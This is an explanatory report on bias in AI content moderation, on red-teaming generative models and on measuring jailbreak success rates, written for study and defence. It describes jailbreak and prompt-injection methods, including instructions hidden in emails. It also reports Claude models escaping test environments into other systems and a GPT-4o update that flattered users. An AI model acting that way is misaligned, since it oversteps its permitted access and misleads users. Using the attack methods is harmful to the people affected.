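Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried two ways of preserving minority views among annotators. One model learned what share of annotators chose each label, and another learned each annotator's labels separately. A model trained on majority labels was about 80% accurate on posts where all three annotators agreed and 58% accurate on disputed posts, and neither alternative did better on the disputed posts. This test is questionable, however, because it apparently still treats the majority's label as correct, so a model that had learned a minority's view would be marked wrong. The researchers recommend recruiting annotators from the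 targeted communities, but warn that reading abuse aimed at their own group can harm them. They call for fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support.

### Matched pairs and reweighted training

Developers can also add a copy of each training sentence that names a different group but keeps the same label, so that the group's name no longer helps the model predict the label. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), swapping pronouns in this way reduced a classifier's accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7. The gap narrowed partly because accuracy on the male examples fell from 98.6% to 96.3%, while accuracy on the female examples rose from 91.3% to 95.6%.

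Pronouns are easy to swap, but many slurs have no equivalent for the majority group, and a true sentence about slavery may become false if it names a different race. Training on pairs left OpenAI's moderation service with a high false positive rate for sentences about LGBT people. Pairs of tweets in two dialects made some of Llama's side-by-side ratings more biased.

Another method gives more weight to training examples from groups that seldom appear in the data. Surana (2026) tested it in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, using a small language model trained on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. The test measured how often the model rated a harmless comment that mentioned a group as less toxic than a toxic comment that mentioned no group. Reweighting raised this rate from 80% to 92% for gay and lesbian people and from 82% to 91% for Muslims.

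But reweighting also made some mistakes more extreme. No harmless comment about gay and lesbian people scored above 0.99 with ordinary training, but 4.3% did with reweighting. That was only a handful of comments, but the same thing happened with comments about Muslims and white people. For example, the score for a statement that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A platform that automatically removes posts with very high scores could therefore remove more harmless posts after reweighting.

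Reweighting can also cause a model to miss more abuse. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026), reweighting reduced false positives on comments mentioning Black people, but the classifier caught substantially fewer of the toxic ones.

### Separate thresholds and conflicting goals

A platform can keep the same model but set a different score threshold for posts about each group. In Surana's test, this achieved little. The model's error rate was 19.9 points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no group, and separate thresholds reduced the gap only to 19.7 points. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 points to 11.2. Most harmless comments had low scores, and the few with very high scores were mixed in with toxic ones, so no threshold could separate the two.

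Even when separate thresholds work, they can't make two groups equal on every measure of fairness. Suppose each group writes 10,000 posts, and the model has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10% for both. 10% of group A's posts break the rules, compared with 2% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 180 of 9,000 | 196 of 9,800 |
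| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 48% |

The model is unbiased in the sense that its error rates are equal across groups. But a flag on a post from group B is more likely to be wrong than right, because group B has fewer violations.

The platform could raise group B's threshold until 83% of its flags are right too. Suppose the model then catches 140 of group B's violations and wrongly flags 28 harmless posts. Group B's false positive rate falls to about 0.3%, so harmless posts from group A are seven times as likely to be flagged as those from group B. The model also misses 30% of group B's violations, compared with 10% of group A's. If the platform instead lowered group A's threshold until only 48% of its flags were right, the model would flag at least 980 of group A's harmless posts, or about 11%.

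No cleverer choice of thresholds avoids this conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the general result to Chouldechova (2017), who showed that for any classifier

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the share of posts that break the rules, PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If p differs between two groups, the other three quantities can't all be equal, unless the model never flags a harmless post or never catches a violation.

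The platform therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for decisions such as detention. By the same reasoning, equal false positive rates seem best for automatic removal, because each false positive removes a post that broke no rule. Equal false negative rates make more sense for choosing which posts a moderator reads.

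Equality can also come from treating one group worse. In the book's worked example, lowering one group's threshold raised its false positive rate from 9.3% to 26.9%, which matched the other group's rate but didn't help anyone in that group.

### Context and Mod-Guide

A model that sees the whole conversation has a better chance of telling a greeting from an insult. In the study by Chance and colleagues, whether annotators wanted to report a post depended partly on whom the slur was aimed at, which earlier messages can reveal. But there is little direct evidence that this extra context corrects bias. Tedeschini and Fasulo's system, which made extra use of users' profiles, did no better than a simpler one, and adding definitions of reclaimed slurs changed models' reasons more than their decisions.

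*Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tried supplying knowledge about a community. The researchers worked with 22 people from Bangladesh's Hindu minority and the Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous ethnic minority. In private Facebook and WhatsApp groups, participants spent a month sharing posts they found insensitive and explaining why. This produced 132 examples, many of which might seem harmless to readers from the majority.

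When someone enters a text, Mod-Guide searches the collection for similar passages and adds them to GPT-4's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4 then writes feedback in one of five roles, such as teacher, mediator or judge. The communities can add new examples without retraining the model.

Two experts, one from each minority, compared GPT-4's answers with and without the collection for ten randomly chosen posts. The Hindu expert found most of the answers somewhat correct, but considered those from GPT-4 alone shallower. One post told people who wanted the army out of the hills, where many Indigenous people live, that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 alone detected nothing hurtful in it. With the collection, it flagged the post as possibly dismissive or condescending, which the Indigenous expert considered more accurate. Both versions missed a vulgar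 insult against Indigenous women in another post.

Fifteen people from majority and minority communities then chose the most useful feedback from the five roles. Their preferences differed by ethnicity but not detectably by religion. Because they only compared the roles with each other, their choices don't show whether the collection made the feedback more useful.

A more serious weakness of the evaluation is that the test posts came from the collection itself, so Mod-Guide could look up an explanation of the very post it was judging. Participants had also found every test post insensitive, so the test can't show how often Mod-Guide would criticise a harmless one. Mod-Guide is a promising way to give a small community some influence over a model without the thousands of examples that training needs, but a platform would have to test it on new posts, including harmless ones, before using it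 to remove posts.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Sending a model's uncertain cases to moderators corrects bias only if the model assigns low confidence to its mistakes, and does so equally for every group. In Surana's test, setting aside the least certain 20% of comments reduced the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 1.26%. This also nearly eliminated the gap between comments mentioning Muslims and comments mentioning no group, but a gap of 13.5 points remained for comments mentioning white people, because the model assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes on those comments.

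Training a model on each annotator's labels separately can make its confidence more useful for finding mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues compared such a model with a majority-vote model on posts where annotators disagreed about whether the content was hateful or merely offensive. When the majority-vote model misclassified these posts, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the model trained on separate labels. A platform could therefore more easily identify the second model's mistakes for review.

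Human review also depends on having enough reviewers and, as Chen and Lee's simulations suggest, on who they are. At Meta, language models have already replaced half of all human review requests, and the company expects them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Some employees said the rollout was too fast and Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta disputes. Even if the averages are right, they don't show whether the remaining errors affect some groups more than others.

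### Appeals

Appeals can correct mistakes that every earlier stage missed. According to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the EU law's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. The 30% isn't an error rate for all moderation decisions, because users choose which ones to contest.

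Correcting only the decisions that users appeal can leave bias in place. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups, and every appeal succeeds. If 40 people in the first group appeal and ten in the second, the first is left with 60 wrongful removals and the second with 90. This imbalance could also affect later models. Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. A group that rarely appeals would supply few of those examples.

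An appeal offers little protection if a similar model decides it. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that users could often appeal wrongful bans only through more AI.

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. According to Euronews (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and it disagreed with the platform in 70% of the 1,400 cases it reviewed where reported hate speech had been left up. But RTÉ reported that platforms rejected many of the centre's rulings or didn't respond, and that most of the content in those cases stayed online.

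### Testing before enforcement

Before a new model removes anything, a platform can check whether it makes more errors on some groups' posts than on others'. This requires a labelled sample for each group, with enough harmless posts to measure wrongful flags and enough violations to measure misses. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips. It wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language couldn't be identified automatically (17%), compared with 4 of 46 harmless English clips (9%). With samples this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2% and 4%, a platform would need more than 1,100 harmless posts from each group.

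The audit did find a clear inequality earlier in the process. The classifier processed only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's text. It split Vietnamese into more pieces than English, so it processed less of the text in Vietnamese clips. An engineer could correct this without new labels or retraining on matched pairs.

Next, the platform can run the model on live posts without enforcing its decisions, and have people check a sample of what it would have removed and what it would have left up. This reveals mistakes before they affect users, including mistakes about current slang and events that an older labelled sample may lack.

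The platform should set limits on the gap in error rates between groups before it sees the results, or it may accept whatever gap it finds. A template in arc42's *content moderation fairness* allows a difference of at most two percentage points in either error rate between any two language or dialect groups. This would still let a model wrongly flag 3% of one group's harmless posts and 1% of another's, even though the first rate is three times the second. A limit on the ratio between the rates would catch this.

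Wikipedia's Automoderator, a tool that automatically undoes bad edits, had a public trial before deployment. Its developers gave editors a spreadsheet for comparing their own judgements of edits with the model's. On the project page, *Moderator Tools/Automoderator*, the developers also asked communities what maximum percentage of wrongful reversals they would accept. They asked only about the overall rate, but a platform could ask about the rate for each group separately.

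Meta says it also tests new systems before they enforce its rules, comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requiring each model to meet accuracy benchmarks. Its description lists fairness among the qualities Meta evaluates but gives no error rates by group. Meta's *integrity holdouts* explains that once a system is running, the company delays enforcement on a small share of violating posts for up to seven days to measure what enforcement achieves. It never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation.

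## Red teaming before release

A platform can test a moderation model before using it by comparing its decisions with people's on a fixed sample of posts. A generative model is harder to test in advance because users can ask it for anything, and some will try to make it fail. In red teaming, testers act as those users so that the developer can fix the problems they find before release.

### An exercise from start to finish

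Suppose a social network plans to launch a chatbot that answers questions in public threads and edits photos. The team first decides which harms to test for. The content policy lists most of them, but the product's features also matter. A bot that posts edited photos directly in a thread makes harassment easier than a private app does, so testers should spend more time on harassment. The team also has to consider ordinary users, such as a teenager asking about diets, as well as malicious ones, such as a man who wants to humiliate his ex-girlfriend.

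The team then recruits testers and decides how much access to give them. Testers who can read the system prompt and turn off the filters usually find weaknesses faster, but those with ordinary accounts give a better idea of what the public could do.

Testers first attack the model by itself, without the input and output checks. If 200 of 1,000 attacks get a harmful answer, the team knows how much the checks will have to catch. The testers then repeat the attacks on the whole product. If the checks stop 190 of the 200, the success rate falls from 20% to 1%. But a way of disguising attacks that gets past the checks could push the rate back towards 20%, a risk the team wouldn't know about if it tested only the whole product.

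A model that can use tools also needs a secure test environment. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents of models reaching beyond their test environments.

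The team scores the answers against written criteria. A model can score well on average and still do badly in one category, so Hao and colleagues recommended setting a minimum share of harmless output for each kind of harm as well as overall.

A new filter is usually a quicker fix than retraining. But a narrow filter may block little more than the prompt the testers used. That seems to have happened with the gory pictures Mindgard got from ChatGPT, where small changes to the prompt got around OpenAI's block. The second round of testing should therefore include attacks the engineers haven't seen. It should also include harmless requests, to check that the fix hasn't caused over-refusal.

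Whoever decides whether to launch a model may have to weigh a tester's unease against good test results. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to its GPT-4o model was slightly off. The company released it because the standard tests and a trial with users looked good. The update flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

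### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

| Testers | Coverage | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Deep, within their own subject | High for each hour of work | Subjects, slang and languages they don't know |
| Large crowds | Many styles and ideas | Low for each attempt, but someone has to sort the results | Whether a technical answer would really work |
| Automated attackers | Thousands of variations on known ideas | Low for each attempt once the system exists | Harms that the scoring model doesn't recognise |

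In early work at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers try to make chatbots of several sizes behave badly (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. Chatbots trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed little change. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so a crowd can have a much narrower range of ideas than its size suggests.

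In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues automated red teaming by having one model write half a million questions for a chatbot and a classifier flag the offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the question writer to provoke such replies, which raised its success rate above 40%. Because the training rewarded only success, the questions also became repetitive, and 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

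As automated attacks multiplied, researchers tested them on different requests and models, which made the results hard to compare. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provided a shared list of 510 harmful behaviours and used it to compare 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. A public list makes comparisons fairer, but developers can train against it, so a good score on an old list may be weak evidence of resistance to new attacks.

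Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared manual and automated attacks in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. Their data came from Crucible, a public site where people practise attacking AI systems, and covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. On some creative problems, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

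The users chose their own methods, so those who wrote attack programs may simply have been more skilled. The challenges also had definite solutions, which suits a program that can try thousands of variations and check each one. It would be harder to check automatically whether a joke about a minority is degrading.

In 2024, human testers had a clear advantage over automated attacks in getting models to comply with harmful requests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had human testers attack defended models over several turns. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated single-message attacks had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences. Some of the testers' advantage came from having several turns, and automated attackers can now hold long conversations too.

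Large developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested that model, reports more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, or about 22 hours each. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violence. They compared answers from GPT-5 and an older model, o3, without knowing which model wrote which, and judged GPT-5's safer about 65% of the time. This is good evidence of improvement, but a comparison can't show how often the safer model still gives dangerous help. The following spring, GAO's investigators got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT and its three main rivals.

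Government testers now also examine some models before release. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements for such evaluations, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Independent groups such as Common Sense Media more often test products after release, because anyone can then open an account.

### Who the testers are

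Testers can report only the failures they recognise. Most of the workers who answered a demographic survey in Anthropic's 2022 study were white and heterosexual, so they may have missed insults that other people would have noticed. Hiring a more varied team helps, but testers who are free to choose what to attack can still drift towards the same few subjects.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind addressed both problems in *STAR*. To spread the attacks more evenly, they told each tester, for example, which rule to try to break and which group to target. When an attack concerned a particular group, they had people inside and outside that group judge the result. Members of the group were more likely than outsiders to find that an answer broke the rules on hate speech and stereotypes. If the judges disagreed strongly, another person read their reasons and made a separate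 assessment.

Testers also have to look for bias by comparing results across groups, for example with paired prompts. They can often do this with material they already have. Hao and colleagues (2023) used 10,226 prompts, 5,638 of them adversarial, and checked the same pictures for both harmful content and differences by gender.

Most of those prompts, 6,887, came from templates. Another 1,861 came from existing databases, 1,265 from sessions with human testers, 210 from a language model and only three from users' complaints. Templates are useful for comparing groups, but they cover only the harms that their writers thought of.

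Published research also has gaps, and developers who borrow its tests inherit them. Zhang and colleagues reviewed work on harmful content and found more studies of OpenAI's GPT models than of any other family. Most of the research dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easy to label, and much less of it dealt with harassment. Testers who judge one answer at a time are likely to miss harassment, because a message may look harmless on its own even when it is the twentieth that someone has sent to the same person.

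The team should repeat the bias tests after every fix. A filter that blocks more slurs might also block more harmless conversation among the people those slurs target, and a second round of attacks wouldn't reveal it.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose testers take 3,000 random requests of the kind users will send, and the model handles every one safely. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

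(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 tests, the rule gives a rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would have 1,000 failures a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at a million requests |
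|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Few teams can have people read three million answers, so evidence for very low failure rates must come mostly from automated scoring, which introduces its own errors.

The limit is much looser for any single kind of harm. Hao's test set contained 203 prompts that sought sexual content. Even if all of them had produced acceptable pictures, the true failure rate for that category could still have been almost 1.5%. Making four pictures from each prompt tightens the limit less than testing four times as many prompts would, because pictures from the same prompt tend to pass or fail together.

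Random samples can also miss failures caused by attackers, who choose their requests deliberately. If ordinary users send 999,000 of a service's million daily requests and never get a harmful answer, while attackers send the other 1,000 and succeed with 20% of them, the service fails 200 times a day. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain only about three from attackers and would have a 55% chance of containing no failures.

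Suppose someone posts a working prompt on a forum, and attackers start sending 10,000 requests a day. Failures rise to 2,000 a day, twice the limit the clean test seemed to establish, even though nobody has changed the model.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each refusal and from each other. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails. About 3% of the attacks succeeded. But when the researchers collected the most effective ones into a test, nearly all the agents they tried broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

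A red team's success rate measures how well certain attacks work, not how many people will use them, so it can't replace the random test. A 20% success rate could mean ten failures a day or ten thousand. The developer needs both tests, and has to keep counting after release to learn how many attackers there are.

### Failures outside the model

A model can pass every test and still do harm in a product. Character.AI's filter caught a message that encouraged violence, but only after the user had seen it. Testing the model would have revealed the message, and testing the filter would have shown that it caught the message, but only someone using the product would have noticed that it did so too late.

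Products also connect the model to material that its developer doesn't control, and prompting the model alone can't test those connections. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had two outside groups spend two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, which let the chatbot read a user's email and other accounts. An attacker could hide instructions in an email for the chatbot to read. The groups reported 47 findings, ten of which OpenAI considered notable, and the company changed how the model handled such material before the launch.

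Changes made after release can cause failures that earlier tests didn't cover. In July 2025, a software update brought back Grok's old instructions, so any test from the previous week had been run on a different version of the product. Developers can guard against this by automatically running a shorter set of tests whenever anyone changes the system prompt, a filter or a connected tool.

A business that builds on another company's model needs its own tests because its changes can affect the product's safety, and the model developer's system card won't cover them. Snapchat's changes probably made My AI safer than ChatGPT in CCDH's tests, but such changes can also make a product less safe.

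### Testing for child sexual abuse images

British developers could face prosecution for creating or possessing child sexual abuse material, even if they made it to check a model's safeguards, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). This gave developers a strong legal reason not to test whether their models could generate such material.

As a partial substitute, testers can send written requests to the input check while the generator is disconnected and see which ones it lets through. They can also test separately whether a generator makes ordinary pictures of children and whether it makes sexual pictures of adults. Neither test shows whether the generator can combine the two.

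Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 offers a way to test this directly. Ministers proposed a technology testing defence in November 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) lists the material it covers as child abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government would authorise particular organisations to test, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records an assurance that testers would have to meet "rigorous conditions".

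Under the same Act, it is a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator designed for child abuse material. But ministers can let organisations possess these generators for purposes such as finding out what the generators can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

The Act protects testers only once ministers have made regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. A company without authorisation still risks prosecution. The defence permits testing but does not require it, so a developer who does not want to know the results can choose not to apply. It also changes only British law, so a company with engineers or servers in other countries would have to check whether the same test was legal there.

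### Duties to test and audit

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using up-to-date methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

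A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. Under the code, they should generally use independent evaluators as well as their own staff. It focuses on four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but the code gives much less guidance on stereotypes or sexualised photo edits. Smaller models, probably including many image generators, fall outside Article 55. The Act's separate testing duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, don't apply yet.

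The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. An auditor who relies too heavily on a platform's own risk reports could miss a product that those reports omit, as X's reports omitted Grok.

The main commitment in the United States is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for controls on a model during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

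In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

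The accord also doesn't define a qualified auditor or explain what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could keep its promise by hiring either a strict outsider or a firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. Financial auditors work under detailed rules on conflicts of interest for the same reason.

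For online platforms, the scope of the audits may matter more than who performs them. Mascellino lists the risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. The list isn't exhaustive, but an auditor could cover every risk on it without testing whether a chatbot undresses people in photos or refuses some groups more often than others. Snap, Character.AI and Midjourney did not sign the accord.

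The federal government has a separate arrangement for examining models itself. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an executive order in June encouraged developers of advanced AI to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that large AI companies met officials in August to settle a voluntary framework, but the government kept the rules private. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. Without the rules, outsiders can't tell which harms the government examines or what happens if a model does badly.

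### Who chooses what to test and publish

Companies still make most of the important choices in red teaming, including which harms to include, how long testers get, which version they see and how much the public learns. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that exercises differed widely in purpose, in what they tested and in the decisions that followed. It warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". Users therefore learn very little from hearing that a product has been red-teamed unless they also get details.

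Some companies have released a model before publishing any details of its safety tests. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, a day after Grok's antisemitic posts, but didn't publish a report on the model's safety tests until late August. People could use the model on X for six weeks before they could check what the company had tested.

Independent researchers can fill some of these gaps, though many companies' terms of use forbid the kind of prompts that red teaming requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action, and proposed that companies promise not to punish good-faith research. To tell researchers from attackers posing as researchers, a company could consider, in part, whether they report what they find and avoid harming anyone.

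Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Neither company had designed or trained for the tests its models faced, which removes one source of bias, but both could still choose what to report.

Companies have a good reason to keep successful prompts private, since publishing them would help attackers. But they can still publish how many attacks they tried in each category, how many succeeded before and after the fixes, and which harms they didn't test.

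## How attack success is measured

Before a company can publish how many attacks succeeded, it has to decide what counts as a success. The result depends on how many times the testers try each request and how they judge the answers, and either choice can change which of two attacks looks stronger.

### The formula

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common definition of the attack success rate (ASR), which amounts to

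sᵢ = the highest value of J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) over attempts t = 1 to Kᵢ

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of requests in the test, qᵢ is request i, and yᵢₜ is the model's answer to it on attempt t. J is the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Testers make Kᵢ attempts at request i, up to a limit of K, and may stop at the first success. The value of sᵢ is 1 if any attempt at request i succeeds and 0 if they all fail.

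The ASR is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer. If testers try 50 requests ten times each, and 20 of the requests get one harmful answer each, the ASR is 40% (20 of 50), although only 4% of the answers (20 of 500) were harmful.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a request has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

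1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400, even though the attack itself has not improved.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so a reader can't convert an average success rate for one attempt into a rate for 90. If half of the requests had a 2% chance of success per attempt and the others had none, the average would still be 1%, but 90 attempts would succeed on only 42% of the requests.

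Studies also use "ASR" with no further label to mean different things. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses it for one attempt per request, while Nguyen's definition allows many. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that papers often leave this unclear and sometimes compare one kind of rate with the other. In one case, researchers reported 89% for their new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had one.

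Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. In an earlier study with a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. Much of an attack's apparent strength can therefore come from repeated attempts.

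The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks better. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B with five calls, an attack that uses a second model to refine its prompts had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for one that makes random changes. With 100 calls, the random attack was ahead, at 96.0% to 91.5%. The five-call result matters more for a service that quickly suspends abusive accounts, and the 100-call result for a model that attackers can run on their own computers. Counting only calls to the target model leaves out some of the computation the first attack needs, because it also has to run its second model.

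The usual rule counts a request as a success if any attempt at it works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule, which counts a request only if every attempt works. Over ten attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time would score almost 100% under the usual rule and 35% under the stricter one. The usual rule suits an attacker who needs only one answer, while the stricter rule measures how reliably the attack works.

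### Three kinds of judge

The simplest method searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so the search counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successes. Of these, 49 came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had a measured attack success rate of 40.8%, compared with 16.8% for the older Llama 3 8B. Removing those 49 would lower the newer model's rate to about 21%. When a language model judged the answers instead, the rates were 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 17.2% for Llama 3.

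Another option is a trained classifier, such as the one included with HarmBench. It can recognise refusals that a list of refusal phrases would miss, but it may misjudge kinds of answer missing from its training data.

The third kind of judge is a language model that follows written scoring instructions. The best-known instructions come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

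score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c the rating for convincingness. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the score between 0 and 1. For example, an answer that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating for both qualities, since it is equally useless to an attacker.

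Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores with people's ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier each overstated it by about 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order to people (a correlation of −0.39).

Jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. Researchers tested this on Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests, so that refusals couldn't affect the result. The attacks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers, and they also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. When the researchers tried to reproduce a 2023 attack on GPT-4 that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The 79% success rate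 reported for translation attacks that year therefore probably overstates how much useful help an attacker would have got.

Better judges still make mistakes, and repeated attempts make at least one mistake more likely. Nguyen's team calculates that if a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, 50 attempts per request will produce an attack success rate of about 40% even if the model never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adjusts reported success rates by multiplying each one by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which relied on many random variations, had the lowest adjusted rate.

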